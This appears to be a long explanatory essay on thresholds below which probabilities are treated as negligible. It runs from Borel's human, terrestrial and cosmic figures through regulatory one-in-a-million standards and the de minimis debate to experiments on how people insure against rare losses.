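The world had more than two billion inhabitants in 1940, but a factor of two hardly matters here compared with the length of time. If 10^-15 is a daily probability, like the figure it comes from, the chance that the event will happen to at least one of two billion people within a century is about 7%. For eight billion people, it is about 25%. Keeping the total for a century below one in a million would also require dividing by the number of days, which lowers the threshold to about 10^-20.

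It is also unclear why the total risk for all humanity should be as low as one Parisian's. A hazard that gives each of a billion people a 10^-15 chance of dying each day will kill about one person every 2,700 years. A government that held every hazard to this standard could hardly allow road traffic. The standard makes more sense for predicting that an event will not happen to anybody, and Borel cared about prediction. But then the starting figure is odd, because it comes from a decision about whether to leave the house, and the Paris accident rate has no bearing on how often a scientist can accept being wrong.

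### Stars, observations and 10^-50

For the cosmic scale, Borel counted observations instead of people. According to Stockwell, Borel was considering the probability that a physical law, such as Newton's mechanics or a law of the propagation of light, is wrong. He put the number of observable stars at 10^9 and the number of observations that human beings could make of them at 10^20. One over the product of these numbers is 10^-29, and he remarked that 10^-50 is well below this.

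| Scale | Borel's threshold | What he counted | 10^-6 divided by the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10^-6 | One person | 10^-6 |
| Terrestrial | 10^-15 | 10^9 people | 10^-15 |
| Cosmic | 10^-50 | 10^9 stars × 10^20 observations | 10^-35 |

The terrestrial figure follows from the human one, but the cosmic figure does not. Dividing the human figure by 10^29 observations gives 10^-35, and Borel went lower by a further factor of 10^15 without stating a reason. At 10^-50 per observation, the probability that the event occurs at least once in 10^29 observations is at most 10^-21, far below the human figure.

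The count is doubtful. Two billion people each making one observation every second would need about 1,600 years to make 10^20 observations. That number is generous but believable as a total for all the stars together. In that case Borel had no need to multiply by the number of stars, and the division gives 10^-26. If he meant 10^20 observations of each star, the same people would need more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

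Guesses about what people will never be able to do also tend to prove wrong. In the 1929 paper, Borel wrote that nobody would ever calculate billions of decimals of π. People used computers to calculate more than a billion in 1989 and have since calculated more than 100 trillion.

A deeper problem is that the cosmic scale mixes the chance of an event with confidence in a theory. The number of observations limits the opportunities for a rare accident, but it doesn't show how confident anyone should be that a law of physics is correct. If Newton's law of gravitation is slightly wrong, it is wrong at every star, so the observations are not independent trials. By 1939 physicists knew that Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's predictions and that Einstein's theory accounts for the difference.

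In a short note of 1930, Borel had proposed a far smaller number, 10^-1000, for probabilities that are negligible across the widest stretches of time and space that people can conceive. Fabrice Pautot (2017) translates the note's opening and conclusion in a question on the physics forum PhysicsOverflow. Borel wrote that the metaphysicist may care that such probabilities are not quite zero, but for the scientist they are zero and the events are "absolutely impossible". Even if 10^150 events had occurred in the history of the universe, the probability that one of them was of this kind would be at most 10^-850. By 1939 his figure for the cosmos was 10^-50, which is 10^950 times larger than the 1930 figure.

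Taken literally, the note implies that ordinary events are impossible. The child who played 2,048 games for Buffon tossed the coin 4,040 times, and the exact sequence of heads and tails that came up had a probability of about 10^-1216. Pautot points out a similar consequence for continuous quantities, such as the exact place where a dart lands. If the board is divided into regions so small that each has a probability below 10^-1000, and all of these probabilities are treated as zero, then the dart cannot land anywhere on the board.

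Borel knew of this kind of problem in pure mathematics. In the 1929 paper he warned that a probability of one is not the same as certainty for continuous quantities. His thresholds can apply only to events that someone picks out beforehand, and nobody had predicted the child's sequence.

Borel's clearest case meets this condition. A typist who knows no German hits keys at random and produces the complete works of Goethe. The probability of a correct text falls below all of Borel's thresholds within the first line. On a typewriter with fifty keys, the probability of typing the first four characters correctly is below 10^-6. For the first nine it is below 10^-15, and for the first thirty it is below 10^-50.

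### Borel's own treatment of the St Petersburg game

If the prizes start at two francs, the price of the St Petersburg game is about 19 francs under the human threshold, 49 under the terrestrial one and 166 under the cosmic one. All three are well below the thousand francs that Borel remarked nobody would stake on the game. The human threshold gives the most believable price, and it is also the appropriate one because the game has a single player.

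Borel was willing to leave out extremely small probabilities here, but he gave another reason for stopping the series. Bru and colleagues quote him as saying that the later terms quickly become "absolutely null" because they represent sums too large for anyone to pay. If a bank that cannot pay in full hands over everything it has, the game is worth about 21 francs when the bank has a million francs and about 31 when it has a billion. In an essay published posthumously in 1958, he compared the players' limited fortunes with the limited energy in Planck's theory of radiation, which cannot supply quanta above a certain size.

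In this game, capping the prize has nearly the same effect as ignoring probabilities below a threshold, because the prize doubles whenever the probability halves. In other games the two methods can give different results. If one lottery ticket in ten million wins ten million francs and the organizers can pay the prize, Borel's argument about payment values a ticket at its full expected value of one franc, but under the human threshold the chance of winning is negligible and the ticket is worth nothing.

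Borel was most interested in a companion game, which he described in 1939 and analysed further in 1949 and 1950. Peter bets against Paul on a fair coin. He stakes 2 francs on the first toss, 6 on the second, 16 on the third and (n + 1) × 2^(n−1) on toss n, and he stops as soon as he wins. If his first win comes on toss n, it covers his earlier losses and leaves him 2^n francs ahead. Peter therefore gets the prizes of the St Petersburg game, with the same probabilities, but pays no entrance fee. Each bet is fair, yet the whole game seems infinitely favourable to him.

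The catch is the money he needs to keep playing. After n losses in a row he is down n × 2^n francs. Borel showed that if the players fix a maximum of n tosses beforehand, the game is fair after all. Each possible win adds one franc to Peter's expected gain, and the run of n losses takes all of it away:

n × 1 − (1/2^n) × (n × 2^n) = 0

Applying Borel's human threshold to this game would give a badly wrong answer. With a maximum of twenty tosses, Peter has a probability of 1/2^20, slightly less than one in a million, of losing every toss. If he treats that probability as zero, he appears certain to gain 20 francs, but losing every toss would cost him almost 21 million francs. Borel includes this outcome in his calculation and correctly finds that the game's expected value is zero for both players.

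### The objection that it can still happen

German writers had rejected this way of thinking before Borel published any figures. The philosopher Johannes von Kries argued in 1886 that calling a very improbable event impossible repeats d'Alembert's mistake. On his view, mathematics can only compare one unlikely event with another and can't establish what will actually happen. For example, it can show that in a million tosses of a fair coin, a share of heads outside the range from 49.5% to 50.5% is about as improbable as 76 heads in 76 tosses.

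In a widely used textbook of 1903, Emanuel Czuber listed Bernoulli, d'Alembert, Buffon and the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan as believers in moral certainty and declared them all wrong, because an event with any probability above zero can still happen.

Borel's work contains two replies to Czuber's objection. In the 1929 paper he conceded the point but argued that people have to act as if water on a fire never freezes, whatever may be possible in the absolute sense. He argued similarly about the unknown digits of π, writing that people can build only a human science, not one for supermen or gods. In the 1930 note he went further and called the events themselves impossible. Czuber's objection refutes this second reply but not the first.

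The dispute between Cournot and von Kries makes a difference when a very improbable event happens. Beforehand, both sides proceed as if it will not, so Shafer and Vovk suggest that the dispute can look like a quibble about words. If a supposedly fair coin lands heads 60% of the time in a million tosses, a follower of Borel may conclude that the coin is not fair, because the theory had ruled this out. Someone who holds strictly to von Kries's position can only say that something very improbable has happened. Almost any scientist would side with Borel here.

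The Russian statistician Aleksandr Chuprov and others preferred a weaker claim, that very improbable events happen very rarely over many trials. Czuber could not have objected to this claim, but it implies only that frequencies are usually close to probabilities. A scientist who estimates a probability from one series of trials still needs something like Borel's stronger rule to assume that the series was not one of the rare exceptions.

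The reply about conduct also has a weakness, which Peter's game shows. How people should act depends on how much they could lose as well as on how probable the loss is. Freezing water is an easy case because there is very little to lose. Borel's scales account for the number of people or observations, but not for what is at stake for each.

### "Borel's law"

Borel called his rule the single law of chance: "events whose probability is sufficiently small never occur". Creationists have made it into a law of nature. According to the National Center for Science Education, an American organization that defends the teaching of evolution, their version holds that any event with a probability below one in 10^50 is impossible. They argue that the origin of life is less probable than this and so cannot have happened by chance. The creationist periodical Acts and Facts makes the same kind of argument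 with William Dembski's smaller figure of one in 10^150.

Every thorough shuffle of a pack of 52 cards refutes this version, because the pack has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders.

Even for an event named in advance, whether a probability of 10^-50 is negligible depends on how many chances the event has to occur. Borel based the figure on the number of observations that people could make of the stars. The oceans contain about 5 × 10^46 molecules of water. If each had a probability of 10^-50 of undergoing some change in any given second, the change would occur somewhere in the sea about every half hour.

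Borel refused to apply his thresholds to the origin of life. In a passage from *Probability and Certainty* (1950), quoted in the blog post that reproduces Stockwell's account, he wrote that the probability is too complex for anyone to calculate even its order of magnitude. He said living things are generally thought to have come from a slow evolution that began with elementary organisms, and that this process involves properties of matter that a calculation based on random combination leaves out. He gave the example of crystals, which nobody would try to explain as atoms falling into place by chance.

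The probability that two hundred coins all land heads in a single throw is about 6 × 10^-61, well below the cosmic threshold. But if someone leaves the heads on the table and rethrows only the tails, all two hundred will usually show heads after about nine rounds.

The post replies that science has advanced since 1950 and that researchers have now published the missing probabilities. It cites the biologist Harold Morowitz, who estimated the chance of forming the simplest organism at one in 10^340,000,000. That figure is for a cell that forms at random, all at once, which is the assumption Borel rejected.

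## One in a million: thresholds in safety regulation since 1961

Borel's figure for the human scale was a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a day. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also chose one in a million, but for the chance of getting cancer over a lifetime from traces of a drug in food. A lifetime has about 30,000 days, so the FDA's standard is about 30,000 times stricter. Other regulators use one in a million per year, or one in a billion per hour of flight. Unlike Buffon and Borel, regulators can make companies act on their numbers, and they mostly use them to decide when a company has done enough.

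### From one in 100 million to one in a million

In 1958 the US Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, in any amount. But no experiment can show that a chemical is perfectly safe. Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, warned that a demand for absolute safety can let in a good deal of danger, because testers end up accepting a small experiment without tumours as proof. Suppose 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour. The true risk P could still be as high as 4.5%, since a risk of that size leaves a 1% chance of seeing no tumours:

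(1 − P)^100 = 0.01, so P ≈ 0.045

Mantel and Bryan, who worked at the National Cancer Institute, proposed to call a dose virtually safe if its risk was no more than one in 100 million. Showing this directly would take about 460 million tumour-free mice. They therefore worked downwards from the doses that laboratories can test. They assumed that each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk at least one standard deviation down a bell curve. Most poisons and drugs show a faster fall than this, so they considered the assumption cautious. A risk of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and one in 100 million lies 5.612 below it. The dose must therefore fall by a factor of

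10^(5.612 − 1.695) = 10^3.917 ≈ 8,300

Mantel and Bryan called the definition of virtual safety arbitrary and expected others to change it. Kelly reports in a 1991 conference paper, *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, that when someone asked Mantel where the number came from, he answered, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

The FDA took up the method because of DES, a synthetic hormone that farmers gave to cattle. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a collection of extracts from the agency's notices, shows how the number changed. In 1973 the FDA proposed one in 100 million, which it described as arbitrary but conservative. In the final rule of 1977 it switched to one in a million. In 1979 it explained that the older figure had been "unduly limiting" without much benefit to public health. It wanted the highest risk that would not significantly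 increase human cancer, so that farmers could go on using the drugs. It admitted that choosing between one in a million and one in 10,000 was difficult, and said it took the smaller number to be careful.

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many people are harmed. If all of the roughly 220 million Americans of 1977 had eaten food at the limit throughout their lives, a risk of one in a million would have meant about 220 cancers in total, or three a year. One in 10,000 would have meant 300 a year, and one in 100 million only two in total. Three cancers a year may well be acceptable in exchange for cheaper meat, but to justify that, the FDA needed to weigh the cancers against the savings, and it didn't show that a one-in-a-million risk is equivalent to no risk.

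The permitted dose also depends less on the chosen risk threshold than on the assumed relationship between dose and risk. Under Mantel and Bryan's assumption, raising the threshold from one in 100 million to one in a million makes the permitted dose only about seven times larger, at roughly 1/1,140 of the dose that the hundred mice survived. If risk instead falls in proportion to the dose, the permitted dose for one in a million is 1/45,000 of the tested dose. A threshold of one in a million is therefore stricter under the proportional assumption than one in 100 million is under Mantel and Bryan's.

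The rule now in force, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), uses the one-in-a-million threshold to set how sensitive a residue test must be. The law allows a cancer-causing animal drug only if inspectors will find no residue of it in the food. The FDA used to count a residue below the one-in-a-million level as no residue. The Justice Department concluded that the law did not support this definition, and the FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002) proposed to delete it, which the agency then did. A company must now supply a test that can detect the concentration that gives test animals a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, and this test must find no residue in the food. If the approved test can detect a tenth of that concentration, the company must meet that lower limit.

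### A year, a working life and an hour of flight

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as the upper limit of what it calls broadly acceptable, for both workers and the public. It reasons that people already face a yearly risk of death of about one in a hundred, averaged over a lifetime, so an additional one in a million hardly changes their risk. Inspectors do not usually press for more safety below this level, but employers must still take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable.

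In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than a tenth of one percent to the risk of accidental death that people near the plant already face. Adler (2007) calculates in *Why De Minimis?* that this comes to about one in 2 million a year. The commission's stated aim was that neighbours should bear no significant additional risk. It adopted the goal as a policy statement to guide its own regulation of reactors, not as a limit that each plant must prove it meets.

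In civil aviation the exposure is an hour of flight. Under the American rule for large airliners, the manufacturer must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable" and that no single fault can cause it. The official guidance puts this at about 10^-9 per flight hour, and European regulators use the same figure. The derivation starts from experience: serious accidents had occurred about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse, so they allowed 10^-7 for all system failures together. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided:

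10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9

This derivation uses the union bound again and is the clearest behind any of the regulatory numbers, although the figure of one hundred is a guess. Engineers study each failure in detail to show that it meets its limit, so none is ignored. A fleet of 5,000 airliners that each fly 60,000 hours logs 300 million hours, so the overall limit of 10^-7 per hour would allow about 30 crashes from system failures over the life of the fleet.

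The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, uses a much higher threshold. According to Adler, it does not regulate a carcinogen if the risk over a whole working life is well below one in a thousand. This goes back to a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene, in which a plurality of the justices required the agency to show a "significant" risk before regulating. Sunstein (2002) cites the opinion for measuring significance by probability. The justices wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk would clearly not be significant, whereas a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the risk from a single drink and the second is from repeated exposure. Someone who has five drinks of water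 a day for 82 years has about 150,000 drinks, and at one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about one in 6,700, or 150 times the FDA's limit.

Converted to a yearly risk for one person, the thresholds compare as follows.

| Threshold | As stated | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Borel, human scale | 1 in 1 million per day | 1 in 2,740 |
| OSHA | 1 in 1,000 per working life | 1 in 45,000 |
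| Aviation, all system failures | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | 1 in 500,000 |
| UK, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million per year | 1 in 1 million |
| US nuclear goal, accidents | 1 in 2 million per year | 1 in 2 million |
| Aviation, one type of failure | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | 1 in 50 million |
| FDA, 1977 | 1 in 1 million per lifetime | 1 in 82 million |
| FDA proposal, 1973 | 1 in 100 million per lifetime | 1 in 8.2 billion |

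(The conversions assume a life of 82 years, a working life of 45 and a passenger who flies 20 hours a year. A pilot who flies 900 hours a year has 45 times the passenger's risk.)

OSHA's threshold is about 1,800 times higher than the FDA's. Part of the gap may be justified, since workers get wages for the risks they take. The harms also differ, because cancer usually comes late in life and is not always fatal, while a plane crash kills people of all ages at once. But Britain's one-in-a-million threshold differs from the FDA's by a factor of 82 only because Britain's covers a year and the FDA's covers a lifetime.

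The decision analyst Ronald Howard named a one-in-a-million chance of death the micromort. When the FDA defended its rule in 1977, it noted that the average American had about one chance in 4,000 of dying in a road accident each year, or about 250 micromorts. The FDA's limit on the risk from a lifetime of eating treated meat is at most one micromort, the same as the average American's risk from road accidents over about 35 hours.

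### Undetectable, accepted or too expensive

People give several reasons for leaving risks of this size alone, and often conflate them. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) help to separate these reasons by distinguishing between ignoring a risk and accepting it. Ignoring a risk means leaving it out before deciding, whereas accepting it means considering it and then deciding that it is worth taking, as a patient may do with a drug that has serious side effects. A good reason for accepting a risk need not be a reason for ignoring it.

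One argument for neglecting a small risk is that its effects disappear in natural variation. Three additional cancers a year would be undetectable in a country where nearly 400,000 people died of cancer in 1977, since chance alone moves such a total by several hundred. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer this argument with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Three substances each add half a percentage point to the probability of death, so each kills five people in 1,000. If hardly anyone would otherwise have died, everybody can see who the five victims are. If ten would have died anyway, a statistician may notice the excess but cannot identify the victims. If a hundred would have died anyway, the five are lost in random variation. Each substance kills the same number of people, so the difficulty of detecting the deaths is no reason to ignore the risk or refuse to pay for reducing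 it.

The nuclear goal has a related weakness. Because the limit is a fraction of existing risk, it rises when other accidental deaths do, and an increase in drug overdoses would be a strange reason to allow more dangerous reactors. The commission assumed about 5 accidental deaths per 10,000 Americans a year. In 2022 the rate was closer to 7, with overdoses the largest cause, and a tenth of a percent of that is one in 1.5 million.

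A different argument is that people already accept risks as large as these. Buffon reasoned this way about death within the day. In *Analyzing the daily risks of life* (1979), the physicist Wilson listed ordinary activities that each carry a risk of one in a million. Ten years earlier, the engineer Chauncey Starr had compared the deaths per hour of exposure from various activities with their benefits. He found that, for similar benefits, people accept risks about a thousand times greater from things they choose, such as skiing, than from things they don't, such as the electricity supply. He also suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease, about one in a million per hour, or 0.9% a year.

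Starr's factor of a thousand between voluntary and involuntary risks means that accepted risks do not support a single threshold. Skiing can be cited for a lenient one and power lines for a strict one. The stricter comparison seems fairer for the FDA, because people who eat traces of a cattle drug have mostly not chosen to. Starr also measured the risks people accept in return for a benefit, and a skier who accepts the danger would still prefer the same slopes without it. His figures can support not paying to remove a risk when the benefit is worth more, but they give no reason to treat the risk as zero. Experiments would be needed to show whether people ignore such risks or only accept them.

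The last argument, about cost, is the best of the three, though it too mostly supports not paying to remove a risk. If a life is worth $10 million, which is close to the figure American agencies use, then removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10 to each person. A regulator should therefore be willing to spend $1 per person on it, but not $500. The decision depends on the price of the precaution rather than on a threshold, and a free precaution is worth taking however small the risk.

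Saving resources can justify ignoring a risk outright only when those resources would mostly go into thinking about it. Adler argues that this is the most promising defence of a regulatory cutoff. Under the expected value rule, a harm counts for gradually less as its probability shrinks, with no sudden change at one in a million, so an official with unlimited time and perfect judgment would not need a cutoff. Real officials have to save effort, and a cutoff might help them. Adler adds that nobody has shown which cutoffs save enough effort to make up for the mistakes they cause. The FDA's cutoff can't save much effort, because a company has to run long animal studies before anyone knows whether a residue is below it.

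### Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma

Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that rational decision making has no place for a threshold of this kind, whatever its value. They first argue that a sensible threshold must depend on how many people face the risk. The philosopher Martin Peterson had suggested that the limit is vague but that a lifetime risk of 10^-12 surely falls below it. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that this would not be so clear in a world of 10^20 people, where such a risk would kill about 100 million. But in a community of 100 people, even a lifetime risk of one in 10,000 for each person leaves a 99% chance that nobody dies of it.

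This leads to a dilemma about who applies the threshold. If each town judges a hazard for its own residents, every town may find it negligible while somebody in the country is almost certain to die. That defeats the purpose of the threshold, which is to remove only risks that will make no difference. If instead one authority judges the hazard for everybody, it has to consider the whole population, future generations and every other hazard. No real official can do that, so the threshold no longer makes decisions easier.

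The point about towns seems right, and the FDA's 220 cancers illustrate it. The other half of the dilemma is weaker. Aviation regulators started from a total risk for the whole aircraft and divided it among the possible failures. To do this they needed only a believable guess at the number of failures, not a complete forecast of the future. Lundgren and Stefánsson could answer that this total covers only system failures, and that a regulator of chemicals has no comparable list to divide by. Still, an approximate budget for the total risk is better than judging each case alone or waiting for perfect knowledge. Aven and Seif, among others, have defended the principle as a practical tool, and Stefánsson and Lundgren reply to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022).

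A further objection applies only to thresholds below which a risk counts for nothing. For example, a committee might have to choose between two playground paints that are alike except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the probability of this is below the threshold, the committee must rate the paints as equally good. But the paint without the chemical is never worse and is sometimes better, so decision theorists say that it dominates the other. Nearly all of them hold that it is irrational to rank a dominated option as equal to or better than the one that dominates it.

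### Smith's alternative: how abnormal would it be?

Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, agrees that a probability threshold fails but thinks people are right to ignore some risks. (Nicholas Smith, a different author, defends the ordinary threshold rule.) Martin Smith starts by contrasting two ways of getting painkillers for a friend's headache. Most people would drive to a pharmacy, despite a slight chance of killing somebody on the way. They would not enter an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket means death, even if the lottery had so many tickets that it was safer than the drive.

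Smith explains the difference by how abnormal each outcome is, meaning how far it would call for a special explanation given the evidence. A death on a short drive would call for one, such as failed brakes or someone running into the road, but the fatal ticket coming up would not, because some ticket had to. The most normal outcomes get rank 0, and more abnormal ones get rank 1, 2 and so on. The decision maker may ignore outcomes above a chosen rank, then rescale the probabilities of the rest and maximize expected value as usual. Smith's theory permits ignoring abnormal risks but doesn't require it, so people may also use the ordinary expected value rule.

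Ranks combine differently from probabilities. The rank of "X or Y" is the lower of the two ranks:

rank(X or Y) = min(rank(X), rank(Y))

This eases a problem that Smith illustrates with asbestos. A man wants to drill into a wall that has a one in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, which is equally likely to be blue or brown. If his threshold is one in 15,000, he must consider asbestos when he lists it as one possibility, but he may ignore both kinds when he lists them separately, because each has a probability of one in 20,000. His decision therefore depends on how he lists the possibilities. With ranks, he cannot dismiss asbestos by splitting it into kinds, because if asbestos is normal enough to consider, at least one kind is too. The list can still affect his decision if the other kind is abnormal enough to ignore, but Smith proves that once the list is detailed enough, splitting it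 further changes nothing.

Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* also answers the dominance objection. He suggests that when two options tie once abnormal outcomes are ignored, the decision maker should break the tie by ordinary expected value, which favors the safer paint.

### The playground paint with numbers

Suppose the riskier paint has one chance in 100,000 of causing a fatal cancer at any one playground, and that 500,000 playgrounds need painting. If the threshold is Buffon's one in ten thousand, each committee may ignore the cancer. If all of them buy the riskier paint, the expected number of deaths is five, and the probability of at least one is about 99.3%.

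Lundgren and Stefánsson's objections both hold here. A tie-breaker helps if the paints cost the same, but if the riskier one is a dollar cheaper, there is no tie, and a committee that ignores the cancer risk buys it. If a life is valued at $10 million, the committee has saved one dollar and caused an expected loss of $100. The country saves $500,000 and loses five lives.

Under Smith's rule, the answer depends on why the paint might be dangerous. The committee may know only that a small share of children have the condition and that one of them may come to play. Smith discusses a similar case in replying to Lundgren and Stefánsson, who had objected that his rule would ignore high levels of the radioactive gas radon in building materials. He answers that a high level doesn't need special explanation just because the average level is known to be low. By the same reasoning, a child with the condition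 needs no special explanation, so the committee must count the cancer. It then compares $100 with $1 and correctly buys the safer paint.

But suppose the danger comes from contaminated batches, and the manufacturer has tested every batch and found no contamination. The one chance in 100,000 is now the chance that the test missed something. A cancer would need a special explanation, so the committee may ignore the risk and save its dollar. Even a ministry that buys paint for all 500,000 playgrounds may ignore it. By the rule for ranks, a missed contamination somewhere in the country is no less abnormal than one at the single playground where it would be least abnormal, although it is almost certain to happen and to kill a child.

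This result is worse than the one the ordinary threshold gives, because a ministry that applied one in ten thousand to the country as a whole would at least notice the 99.3%. Smith raises a problem of the same form, about a roof on 20 supports that falls if any one of them fails. Each support has passed its inspection, so each failure is abnormal, and so is the collapse, even if it is fairly probable. Smith leaves the problem open. He correctly points out that a probability threshold also fails if someone lists the possible collapses finely enough, but an engineer can avoid that by adding up the probabilities first, which doesn't help with ranks.

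## Experiments on which probabilities people ignore

Buffon took it as a fact that a sensible man disregards a chance of about one in ten thousand, while Gibbon doubted that the man would stay calm once he thought about that chance. Psychologists and economists have tested claims of this kind since the 1970s, mostly by offering people insurance. Someone who treats a loss as having probability zero should pay nothing to insure against it, however large the loss. If people have a threshold, they should stop buying insurance below it.

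### Insurance against rare losses

In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), the psychologist Paul Slovic and four colleagues reported a series of insurance games, including one in which players ran an imaginary farm and could insure it against five natural hazards. Rarer hazards caused larger losses, keeping the expected loss at $495, and insurance always cost $500. A player hit by the rarest hazard would lose the farm. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein give the results in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*. The last column of the table comes from *To Insure or not to Insure?*, in which Theil gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices, with a premium equal to the expected loss.

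| Probability of loss | Insured, farm game | Insured, Vienna students |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | not offered | 60% |
| 1 in 500 | 33% | not offered |
| 1 in 200 | not offered | 59% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 57% |
| 1 in 20 | 52% | 42% |
| 1 in 10 | 49% | 37% |
| 1 in 4 | 73% | 28% |

The 1977 paper discusses two explanations for the farmers' choices. Either people refuse to insure against losses whose probability is below some threshold, or each further dollar lost hurts them less than the one before, which makes one big loss seem less bad than its size suggests. A threshold that everyone shares does not fit the figures, since a third of the players insured even at one in 500. Some people must also have had reasons other than a threshold for declining, since 27% went without cover at one in four, which hardly anyone would call negligible.

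Later experiments often gave different results. As Theil recounts, Hershey and Schoemaker found the opposite pattern in 1980, with more people insuring against the rare, large losses. In 1994 Loubergé and Outreville found that people preferred to insure against rare losses when the questions came singly and in mixed order, but showed no clear preference when the questions came as an ordered group.

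Theil blames the 1977 result on the experiment's format, in which people drew balls from imaginary urns and lost points instead of money. He stated the risks as losses per thousand and the amounts in money, and his students insured most often against the rarest loss. His explanation fits the urn games better than the farm game, which already used dollars. But Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2008) designed an experiment to remove the flaws of earlier ones, reported in *Insurance Purchase for Low-Probability Losses*, and also found that people bought more cover against the rarer losses. So it looks doubtful that people generally leave losses uninsured because those losses are rare, at least for probabilities of around one in 1,000 and above.

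### Some pay nothing and others pay too much

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%. At that probability the expected loss was four cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more than four cents, a split that an average can hide.

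In a second experiment, McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%. The same split appeared and lasted through 50 rounds. The bidders may not have learned much from experience, because at 1% a round, 50 rounds have a 61% chance of passing without a loss. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) found a similar division with large sums and very small probabilities. When they left the probability vague, fewer people refused to pay anything, and those willing to pay offered more.

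This split is hard to reconcile with economists' usual models, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) point out that such models predict that people will fully insure against any sufficiently rare loss, even at a bad price. They argue that people exaggerate low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones.

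In *Black swan protection*, Morone and Ozdemir (2012) asked people for the lowest probability at which they would insure, and also observed whether they bought insurance. The 96 participants, in Germany, first earned some money and then had a chance to protect it. Half of them could buy insurance at a price equal to the expected loss. When they stood to lose everything, 79% bought it at a 1% probability of loss and 71% at 0.5%. Yet the mean stated thresholds in four situations ranged from 3.7% to 9%.

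These answers are hard to reconcile with the choices the same people had just made. The 9% came from a situation in which 79% had bought cover at 1%. For both figures to be right, the other 21% would need thresholds averaging about 39%. Morone and Ozdemir concluded that most people had no specific threshold, but people may have one and be unable to report it.

In *The impact of regret and worry*, Robinson and Botzen (2018) found that, among 1,041 Dutch homeowners, those who worried about floods or expected to regret being uninsured had lower thresholds for flood insurance. This fits the philosopher Bradley Monton's view that thresholds are personal, but it also suggests that one person may have different thresholds for different hazards. A homeowner who worries about floods and never thinks about fire could insure against a flood and ignore an equally likely fire.

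### A cutoff of one in 32?

For the St Petersburg game, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring any probability below one in 32, about 300 times Buffon's threshold. Neugebauer (2010) tested this in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* with versions of the game in which the prize starts at one euro and doubles until it reaches a fixed maximum. If people ignore probabilities below some level, they should not offer more to play when the maximum is raised beyond the prize that has that probability.

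In the first of three experiments, 137 economics students in Hanover bid their own money for games with a maximum prize of €250, €1,000 or €10,000, or with no limit. The median bids were all between €1.50 and €2.01. In the second, 361 people in a university restaurant said what they would pay to play. The median was €1 for a maximum prize of €10, €2 for €16, and €3 for every maximum from €32 to €1,000. An auction among more than 230 students in Granada produced a similar pattern. Neugebauer concluded that people ignore probabilities below one in 32.

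Other explanations of the data are possible. Raising the maximum prize from €32 to €1,024 raises the expected value from €3.50 to €6. But someone who values winnings by their square root, as Cramer proposed, would raise his price only from €2.50 to €2.84, even if he ignored no probabilities. Mean bids in Granada rose by six cents, and individual bids varied so much that a 34-cent rise could easily go undetected in groups of about 50 students. In the restaurant, the mean offer rose from €3.56 to €5.91, nearly as much as the expected value, though a few very high offers account for much of the increase. The people who named €50 or €100 refused to play when the researchers offered them the game for €5.

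Neugebauer bases his case on failing to find significant differences between the longer games. In the first experiment, each test had only about a 30% chance of detecting a small difference. He reports a higher chance for the tests combined, but he calculates it by multiplying their error rates. That is valid only if the tests are independent, and these tests share a group of participants.

Robin Hanson, an economist quoted in the blog post *People neglect small probability events*, doubts that either risk aversion or a general neglect of chances below 5% explains the results. He suspects that people limit how many possibilities they consider at once. Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, also found low bids for a game played for real money, usually less than twice the smallest prize. They suggest that people bid close to the median result. Such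 bidders ignore the long games but have no fixed threshold, and they should offer more per game when they can play many times, as the participants did. Experiments continue, including one in Mattalia (2025), *The Saint Petersburg Paradox and Its Solution*.

Even if Neugebauer is right about the coin game, one in 32 cannot be a general threshold, because people would not ignore a one-in-32 chance of dying today.

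### Noticing a risk without noticing its size

Few of these experiments test probabilities as low as Buffon's one in 10,000. Perfors and Van Dam did so in *Human decision making in black swan situations* (2018), with 519 Americans who each held between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth ten cents per thousand. One group chose between a small gain with no risk and a larger gain with roughly a one-in-1,000 chance of losing every point. For the other group, the smaller gain carried a one-in-10,000 chance of losing every point, and the larger gain a 15-in-10,000 chance.

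Participants in the first group slightly preferred the safe option. In the second group, a clear majority chose the larger gain, although its risk was fifteen times higher. People who treated all these probabilities as zero would have taken the larger gain in both groups. Perfors and Van Dam suggest that people notice whether a risk is present but hardly distinguish one tiny risk from another.

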